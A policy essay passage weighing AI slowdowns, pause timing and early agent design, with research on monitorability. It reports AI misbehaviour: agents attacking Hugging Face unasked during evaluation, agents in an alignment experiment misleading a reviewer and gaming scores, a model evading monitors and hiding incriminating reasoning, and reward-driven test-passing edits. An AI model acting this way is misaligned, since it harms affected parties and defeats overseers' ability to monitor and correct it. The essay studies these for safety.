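*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of Plan A's co-authors, explains why the plan lets chips accumulate. Inspectors can watch and defend chips, whereas algorithms leak to secret projects. Extra chips also let developers choose safer methods that use more computation. The co-author admits that if the deal broke down, the extra chips could easily make things worse than if there had been no slowdown. Another contributor to the plan estimates about a 50% chance that a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of this happening is about 19% in the first three years and a further 31% in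 the next seven, when far more chips would be available.

The plan's remedy is to build new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them. Each country would keep a smaller stock of chips elsewhere, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal. Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. The country that kept to the deal would then have to either join the race or lose nearly all its own data centres along with the violator's. Since factories and robots could quickly replace the chips, both sides would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

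Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, with a ban on new chips and chip factories while methods improve slowly. This would leave much less unused capability, though better methods leak more easily than chips and may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. The main argument is that a mistake would be easier to correct. Governments that regretted the ban could allow more chips later, but they would find it very hard to dismantle valuable data centres once they were built. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, and remains broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

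### When a faster transition is more dangerous

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a pause during which computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a developer's research capacity doubles every year. Without a pause, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. If the developer instead pauses for D months at the start, the model implies that it reaches the end in month T, where

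2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(D/12) − 1

| Pause at the start | Development time after the pause | Delay to the final date | Share of the pause lost to faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 56% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 48% |
| 60 months | 1 month | 43 months | 28% |

The last column shows the clawback, which is the share of a pause's delay that is later lost to faster progress. For pauses of one or two years it is close to Christiano's 0.5, although Gan's model is about chips and Christiano's figure was a guess about agent design. If a later day is worth two present ones, the 12-month pause loses slightly more than it gains, not counting what researchers learn during it. A longer pause loses a smaller share of its delay, but the transition afterwards is much more abrupt, and after a five-year pause the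 developer makes 18 months' worth of progress in one month.

A shorter transition isn't always more dangerous. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger, unfamiliar one. After a pause, the developer spends less time at each later level of capability, so the danger from models in use falls. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the developer waits with a more dangerous model in use.

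This result assumes that moving from one level to the next carries the same total danger at any speed. If moving twice as fast more than doubles the danger per month, the faster progress after a pause can add risk. Gan identifies this as the worry behind overhang. This worry seems plausible for autonomous systems, since developers may find a fault only after watching an agent work for weeks, but nobody has measured how the danger changes with speed.

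Growing computing power also makes a pause harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country starts six months behind a leader that has stopped, and would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After both countries have paused for 24 months, it would need only 5.7 months, although the difference in capability hasn't changed. The leader therefore has less time to discover and answer a violation, and both countries have to spend more on monitoring. After about 19 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, still well short of the five-year stop to frontier development in Plan A.

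## What the time gained by delay can be used for

A pause can slightly lower the risk even without safety research, as in Gan's example, but people who want a delay usually expect much more from it. They think researchers, governments and the public would use the time to make strong AI permanently less dangerous.

### What a year buys

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that even if a huge effort gained only a couple of years, the delay could still be very valuable. Safety research would continue during that time. Each extra year would also add about eight billion person-years of human activity, and only a tiny fraction would have to go into the problem. Relations between countries change often, so an agreement that is impossible now may become possible. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic began, and a worried public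 might make a longer delay possible. If the alternative is disaster today, a few years of random events are probably an improvement.

Only the first of these reasons depends on anyone using the time well. The others depend on circumstances improving, but circumstances could also get worse. Delaying for those other reasons is a good gamble for someone who thinks the present course will almost certainly lead to disaster, but a poor one for someone who thinks it is fairly safe.

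Grace also doubts that a delay would have to be so short, because regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer. One of her examples is the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban supports her claim that societies can restrain a valuable technology for decades, but it also shows how much harm caution can do.

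Amodei saw little use for extra time in 2023, but he now thinks there is plenty to do with it. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how training goes right and wrong. He gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026 because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. If that estimate is right, a one-year delay would at least double the time available to fix the problem first.

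He also wants time for outside evaluators to confirm that companies have made their models safe, and for society to decide how to use them. This work may not speed up when models improve. For example, some of the monitoring technology for Plan A must be ready before governments rely on it. For institutions, a year gained early may therefore be worth at least as much as one gained late.

### A year at the start or a year at the end

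For technical research, the timing of a delay may matter more than its length. Suppose making strong autonomous systems safe takes 7 units of work. Researchers complete 1 unit a year until the final year, when AI is good enough at research to raise the rate to 3. If they have three years, they complete 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 units, which is too few.

An extra year at the start gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 units, which is still too few. An extra year at the end gives 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. Eight more months at the end would be enough, whereas a delay at the start would have to last two years. Grace also mentions that it might be better to save the slowdown for later if there is a limit to how much anyone can slow AI down and safety research works better with more advanced AI. She knew of no decisive analysis either way.

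A late delay is better only because AI adds 2 units of work a year, so the advantage disappears if that work is wrong.

| Share of the AI's work that is sound | No delay | Extra year at the start | Extra year at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 units | 6 | 8 |
| Three quarters | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Half | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| None | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If nobody notices the errors, researchers who add a year at the end will believe they have done 8 units of work in every row. When only half of the AI's work is sound, they will go ahead with only 6 sound units. A late delay could be more dangerous than no delay if researchers who knew they had done only 5 units would have held the system back.

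### Agents that repair other models

One recent experiment tests whether AI help is real. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that remove a known fault from a model. They chose ten faults, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. The models to be repaired were small ones that anyone can download. For each fault, the experiment ran as follows:

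1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An automated monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The method trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
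5. A separate program scored the result, the agent posted it to a shared forum, and the cycle began again. This continued for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each fault had three to five such tests. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one score unimproved got zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

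For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on an additional test that was hidden from the agents. The gains mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, so their success depended on people having built several good tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so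 some of the difference comes from luck and repetition. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

In the most relevant test for a late delay, which was small, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired model scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

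These results are good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of faults that people already know how to measure. They also suggest that AI's later help depends on earlier human work. In a single trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7% when the literature survey was left out. On the same fault, 98% of the agents' methods built on one approach published by human researchers in 2023. In the model with 7 units, research done in the first two years may therefore raise the rate in the last year. If so, an early delay would be somewhat more valuable than the simple sum implies.

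### Research that nobody can score

An agent can sometimes run a test to find out whether its method failed, but much of alignment research has no such test. For instance, someone may have to judge whether a safety argument still holds for a system that nobody has built. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent sabotages anything. Developers who know they have no solution can wait, but these unnoticed errors would leave them confident that they had found one.

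Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because it avoids this problem, so their results don't refute the argument. They add that some faults are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. The agents could try about 150 methods per fault because each method needed only half an hour of training. If each trial took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to try as many.

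A monitor flagged cheating in only 39 of the experiment's 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of these became the reported method for any fault. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and these agents weren't trying hard to evade it. A more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

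This can overturn the conclusion about timing. Suppose five of the seven units are questions of judgement that AI can't be trusted with. People then need five years for those, however quickly AI finishes the other two. With three years available, the delay needs to last two years, and it makes no difference whether those two years come at the start or the end.

### One or two years, or many

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland, writing for AI Futures, does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. He calls those plans nebulous. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a long international slowdown.

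Part of the disagreement is about what counts as enough. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% (an invented figure) and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk after two years | Time until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 28 years |
| 50% | 5% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.3 years |

In the middle row, both of them could be right. Two years of delay cut the risk by three quarters, which is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is far too high for someone who wants to be confident of survival.

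The rest of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei's estimate makes sense if the faults of today's models resemble those of later ones, so that developers can find and fix most of them by experiment. Lifland's makes more sense if superintelligent systems will pose problems that no experiment on current models can resolve. Chen and colleagues' repairs carried over to somewhat larger models, which is some evidence for Amodei's view of known faults. But it is little evidence about much stronger systems, and they didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. The evidence so far doesn't justify confidence that two years would be enough.

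### Deaths during the wait

A delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Grace acknowledges that slowing down may mean giving up her own generation's hope of such technologies.

The most detailed attempt to weigh this cost is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Going without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest expected lives, and deliberately leaves out future generations.

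His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

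The second model allows waiting. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Meanwhile, safety work reduces the AI risk at a continuous rate r. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more AI risk than it adds in ordinary deaths. From Bostrom's formula, the best moment to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch comes at a risk of 18.6%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waiting times:

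| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough if safety research is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. The best length of wait can change a lot with the assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% and slow progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people also value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

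Bostrom then splits the wait into two periods: before AGI (roughly, AI with human-level ability in all areas) exists, and between building it and deploying it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" early in the second period, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. If he is right, the best plan is often to move quickly to AGI and pause for some months or a few years before deployment. This agrees with the simple model in which a late year is worth three early ones, because both assume the windfall.

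A late pause also allows testing. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10% or 80%, passing three tests raises the chance that it is the safer kind to 99%. If the possible risks are 10% and 20%, three passes raise that chance only to 59%. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't show that a fairly safe one is safe enough.

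The plan also assumes that developers can contain an undeployed system while they study it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation at the time. Bostrom admits that competition leaves a single company little room to pause late, and that an early pause that seems pointless could make people less willing to pause again. He doesn't claim that his models settle what governments should do.

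Bostrom's formula also overstates the current death rate. It uses 2.5% a year because it spreads deaths evenly over a 40-year average, but most people alive today are young and will die much later. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people, so the formula makes a short wait look about three times as deadly as it is. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 8.6 years.

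### Whose lives count

The most serious objection is that Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to the people who would never be born if AI killed everyone. He says openly that he excluded them and that other considerations matter, but even moderate concern for future people changes the result. Suppose extinction also destroys a future worth as much, in total, as the 1,400-year lives that people alive today might gain, and that waiting doesn't reduce the value of that future. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, adding this to Bostrom's formula extends the best wait from eight months to about seven years. If the future is worth ten times as much, the best wait is about 28 years.

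Some philosophers can reject this addition because they deny that failing to bring people into existence harms anyone, but they still have to accept an unpleasant consequence of the first model. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the model, a launch would then be justified even if it were certain to kill 97% of humanity and the remaining 3% got 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would agree to that. A 97% chance of killing everyone spreads the risk more equally, but it would probably end the human race, which killing 97% of people would not.

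How much a delay harms people now alive also depends on what it holds back. Grace thinks that narrow AI systems could plausibly do a lot for medicine and longevity without any general agent. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay does at current death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely that is. If it is at all likely, a restriction on autonomous loops that exempts medical tools would lead to far fewer deaths than a halt to all AI progress.

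## Designing autonomous systems early, and whether early choices last

Developers who don't want to wait can build autonomous systems while models are still weak, and settle how such systems work before their mistakes become dangerous. This approach, early shaping, tries to fix four layers of a system:

- how it divides a job, either into steps that a person would recognise or inside a single model
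- whether its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes down, stays in text that people can read
- which files, accounts and commands it may use, and when it must ask
- what it logs, and whether an outside body has certified it

In 2023, much of the case for building agents early depended on how they divided a job. Several researchers thought agents assembled from readable parts were an unusually safe route to powerful AI, so it mattered whether that design would last.

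### Goals written in plain language

Most agents of 2023 were scaffolds around a language model that had learned mainly to continue text. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, call them language agents. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents run on GPT-3.5. Each resident works like this:

1. A text file gives the resident's occupation, relationships and goals.
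2. The software adds everything the resident observes to a file of memories, in ordinary sentences.
3. The model rates the memories for importance and sometimes draws general conclusions from them, which go into the same file.
4. The model receives the goals and the most relevant memories and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

Anyone can open the files to see what a resident is trying to do, and can change its goal by editing a sentence.

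Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three problems. The first is that developers often reward the wrong thing. In a boat-racing game, a program that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. A language agent needs no such score, because its developers can tell it in words to finish the race. The second is that a program may learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. A program meant to collect apples and avoid monsters also learned to collect shields, and kept doing so when there were no monsters. A language agent's files can list apples as the goal and shields as part of a plan. The third is explaining what a system does. People can explain a language agent's behaviour from its recorded goals and beliefs, much as they explain each other's.

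To estimate the benefit, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's figures for the chance that people catastrophically lose control of human-level AI once it exists:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1

They think language agents should lower this by about a factor of ten. They expect the two factors of 0.4 to fall most: the chance that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, and the chance that misaligned systems go on to disempower humanity. Dividing each by three would divide the total by nine. These numbers are judgements, and they apply only if people keep building powerful AI as language agents.

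A reader of the paper raised a more basic difficulty. People write down only some of their beliefs and hold the rest in their brains, and the same may be true of an agent with readable files but an unreadable model. In a version of the paper for *AI & Society*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write more cautiously that language agents function as though they had beliefs and desires. Another critic, Yum, objects that an AI that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini answers that the central claim concerned only people losing control of AI. That is fair, but it doesn't address the misuse problem.

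Christiano's timing argument was about the same agents, and he had further reasons to think them safer. Each step in a scaffold is roughly a guess at what a person would do or approve of, so developers don't have to define a measurable goal that the system could game. A good scaffold also lets them reach a given capability with a weaker model. He expected hidden agendas to be less likely when developers relied less on optimising one large model end to end.

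The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished two sources of an agent's goal-directedness. When it comes from the scaffold, people can read the system's plans and rewrite its goals, but fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model to do well at some task) forms goals in the model's weights, where nobody can read them. He therefore wanted developers to fine-tune for qualities such as honesty and to avoid selecting models for success at broad tasks in the outside world. He worried about combining the two methods because a model that had acquired goals through training might misrepresent them in its readable notes.

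### One failed test in both designs

In the export-button example, the agent's repair makes a test fail because the invoice code relied on the old behaviour. Suppose two agents with different designs both respond by rewriting the invoice code, and an inspector later tries to find out why they did so.

| What the inspector wants to know | Scaffold of readable steps | Agent trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
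| What the goal was | A sentence in a file | The same sentence in the prompt, plus any aims that training has rewarded, which no file records |
| How the plan changed | A numbered plan, saved before and after the test failed | Perhaps a plan in the chain of thought, perhaps none |
| Why it changed the invoice code | The output of a separate step that listed the options and gave a reason | The edit itself, possibly with a remark about the failed test |
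| Where someone could have stopped it | Between any two steps | Wherever a command needs permission |
| How to prevent a repeat | Rewrite the goal or the instructions for one step | Retrain the model or tighten its permissions |

If developers rewarded the second agent for passing tests, it may have learned to make whichever edit passes them soonest. An inspector could discover that tendency only by comparing many jobs. With the scaffold, the inspector can find the step where the choice was made and rerun the job from there.

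But the scaffold's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. The reason the scaffold records also comes from a network that nobody can read, so it may not be the real reason. Permissions and logs work about equally well in both designs, since each agent has to issue a command to change a file.

### What Christiano and Habryka expected

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano's 2023 post in its comments. He wrote that AutoGPT, the best-known scaffold of the time, didn't work, and that he knew of hardly any task on which splitting the work between separate calls to a model beat a good prompt. He expected the fastest route to capable agents to be more end-to-end training in complicated environments. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop, because the results would be hard to audit or align. He also predicted that as models improved,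 their written reasoning would become a less faithful record of how they reached their answers, and that they would come to do the same work internally.

Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap answers, its answers after written reasoning and its answers with tools would grow. Another commenter took a middle position, expecting people to hack together passable scaffolds for many tasks before anyone trained a model to do them well.

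Habryka was right about the training. Scaffolds still run the commands, and some products show the user a plan, but better coding scaffolds bring only small gains, which suggests that most of the skill has moved into the model. Christiano was also right that written reasoning and tools would matter a lot. In 2024 OpenAI trained models to write out many steps before answering, and they began to solve problems that earlier models could not.

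The two men had treated readable steps and end-to-end training as competing approaches, yet for about two years developers had both. The new models reasoned at length in text that people could mostly follow. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading that text for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. When OpenAI followed the training of two models, o3 and GPT-5.1, it found little loss of readability on average, although the reasoning became shorter and less revealing on some tasks that needed little of it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a possibly fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider it when making design decisions.

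Cotton-Barratt's account of language models helps to explain why they write so much. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can do only a limited amount of computation for each. A long calculation therefore has to pass through the text. As a rough simplification,

fewest tokens of reasoning = steps that must happen in sequence / (layers in the model × passes through them per token)

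A 100-layer model would need at least 100 tokens to solve a problem that takes 10,000 sequential steps. If the model could go through its layers twice for each token, the minimum would be 50, and with ten passes it would be 10. Real models write many more tokens than the minimum, but readable reasoning depends partly on the limit on steps per token, which developers can relax.

### Astra's reasoning

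OpenAI relaxed the limit in GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. Astra uses recurrent depth, in which information from a later layer returns to an earlier one before the model writes anything. Each extra pass does some reasoning that never appears as text, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Doubling the depth would halve the minimum amount of writing in the simplified formula.

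Two kinds of test nevertheless show a large change. OpenAI gave models more than 13,000 tasks that measured how well they could alter their own reasoning text when instructed to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the success rates for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

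A low score is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text is less likely to be able to disguise it. OpenAI had made this point six months earlier in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

The other test, by an independent group, measured reasoning without written steps. Understanding AI reports that Astra's odds of solving a task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved 30% of such tasks, for example, Astra would have solved about 79%.

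In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. It found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors, mostly in tests that told the model to try. It saw no evidence of coded messages hidden in ordinary text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitor that raised those flags relies on the reasoning text, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning is less informative.

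### Why readability erodes and what can restore it

OpenAI still hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work during training, a design choice it made early. A grader that marked down suspicious reasoning would reward the model for writing acceptable reasoning, whether or not the model's behaviour improved. Hiding the chain of thought removes that direct incentive.

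However, readability can decline without anyone training against it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies several causes. Learning to predict text more accurately makes models better at reasoning without writing, as do some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and so can training on text from other models. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

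This partly supports Pachocki, who said in September that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Every developer wants a model that predicts text more accurately, so an agreement to avoid recurrent depth would remove only some of the pressure. But OpenAI measured two imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors in some trials.

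The loss may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The method needs no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less readable in different ways, and monitoring improved for all three. These were test models prepared for the experiment, so we don't yet know whether the method works on a frontier model whose developer wants short reasoning because it costs less to run.

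The need for more computing is likely to be the bigger obstacle. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. By those figures, a developer that avoided looping would need two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. Inc. Russia describes a similar tradeoff in OpenAI's earlier work, where a smaller model that reasons at length sometimes matches a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy, which gives the leading companies another reason to prefer it.

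### A certificate for the level of autonomy

An outside certificate could fix permissions more firmly than a developer's own settings. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. It applies to one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives an outside body a private, working copy of the agent.
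2. It also submits an "autonomy case", with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level.
3. The outside body runs its own tests.
4. If the evidence holds up, it issues a certificate, which the developer stores with the agent so that other developers and agents can read it.

A government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company could issue the certificates. Evaluators would use an agent's certificate to decide what to test. They would check whether an agent that must consult its user asks at the right moments, and would concentrate on long-term planning for an agent that runs alone.

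Feng and colleagues also see a danger in tests that only measure whether an agent can finish a job alone. Suppose one agent earns money without help and another fails until a user clicks to approve a step. A test of unaided success would rate the second agent as much safer, but the two are about equally risky if the user approves everything. In that case, a certificate that the agent needs approval gives little assurance of safety.

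Updates are the main threat to certificates. A new tool or a change of model can alter how the agent behaves, so the developer has to renew the certificate, though minor changes could get a faster review. A company that adds a tool every week would need about 50 renewals a year for each agent. If the issuer approves most of them with little scrutiny, the certificate will gradually stop describing the agent accurately.

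On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who will examine models during training and internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess, among other things, whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. These assessments go deeper than an autonomy certificate because they include training, but they last only months and cover one company.

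### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that applies to any attempt to shape a technology early. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

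The history of readable agents fits this fairly well. In 2023, developers would have given up little by requiring agents to work in readable steps, but agents were so weak that nobody could show what such a rule would prevent. By late 2026, OpenAI could measure the loss of readability in detail, and the design that contributed to the loss was already part of the company's main product.

Ignorance was only part of the problem. Habryka described the likely course of events three years in advance, and Cotton-Barratt warned that end-to-end training might make transparent scaffolds obsolete. Companies adopted the new training because it worked better, so earlier knowledge might have changed little without a rule or a commercial reason to act on it.

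AI models are also easier to replace than most established technologies. Developers train new models every few months, whereas a city built around cars can't be rebuilt in a year. Early choices about how models reason, good or bad, are therefore less permanent than Collingridge's dilemma implies.

Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can easily correct after finding a mistake. For autonomous systems, that supports using permissions the owner can tighten at any time and keeping records that show when a choice has failed. It also counts against letting a business depend so heavily on an agent that it couldn't operate with the agent switched off.

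### How a small lead becomes permanent

Cotton-Barratt hoped that readable designs might survive as DNA has. A basic design can survive evolution even if it isn't the best possible, because so much else has been built on it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this idea mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Each buyer has a natural preference, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them.

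Suppose cautious developers value a readable design at 8 points and an opaque one at 5, while hurried developers value them the other way round. Each earlier adopter of a design adds one point to its value, through shared software and experienced engineers. A hurried developer then chooses the readable design if

5 + readable adopters > 8 + opaque adopters

This is true once the readable design is at least four adopters ahead. From then on everyone chooses it, and its lead can only grow. The opaque design wins in the same way if it gets four ahead. If the two kinds of developer are equally likely to arrive next, then until one design is four ahead

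chance that the readable design wins = (4 + its current lead) / 8

| Lead of the readable design | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 100% |

Two early adopters raise the chance from 50% to 75% without improving the design. The same two adopters would make no difference if they arrived when the opaque design was already ten ahead. This is a good argument for acting early if the model's conditions hold.

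An early lead may not last if the designs' own merits change. Suppose the readable design is ten adopters ahead when a new training method improves the opaque one. An improvement of more than 7 points wins over the next hurried developer, and one of more than 13 points wins over the cautious ones as well. The lead protects a design only while it outweighs the difference in performance, which in AI can change a lot within a year.

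The other condition is that adopters benefit from each other's choices. This varies between the layers of an agent. An agent has to work with other companies' software, so developers benefit from a common way of connecting tools. Anthropic published one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it within months. But a customer's software works just as well with a model whose reasoning nobody can read, so Arthur's mechanism does little to protect readable reasoning, however many developers start with it.

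### Which layers last, and who decides

| Layer | What keeps it in place | What displaces it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division into readable steps | Easier checking and repair | End-to-end training that performs better | Mostly displaced, though some products still show plans |
| Readable reasoning | Training on human text, and restraint by developers | Better models, recurrent depth and the cost of long reasoning | Weakening at the frontier, perhaps partly recoverable |
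| Permissions | Connections to customers' software, and the need for security | Tired reviewers and faster machines | Controls remain, but automated checks often replace the person |
| Logs and certificates | Investigations, audits and liability | Confidentiality and constant updates | Companies keep logs, while autonomy certificates are only a proposal |

Structure outside the model tends to last longer because a developer can replace the model without changing that structure. But a permission system can survive while its purpose changes. In Claude Code, for example, an automated check now handles most of the requests that used to go to a person. Early design choices are therefore more likely to give later agents working controls than to ensure that a person uses them.

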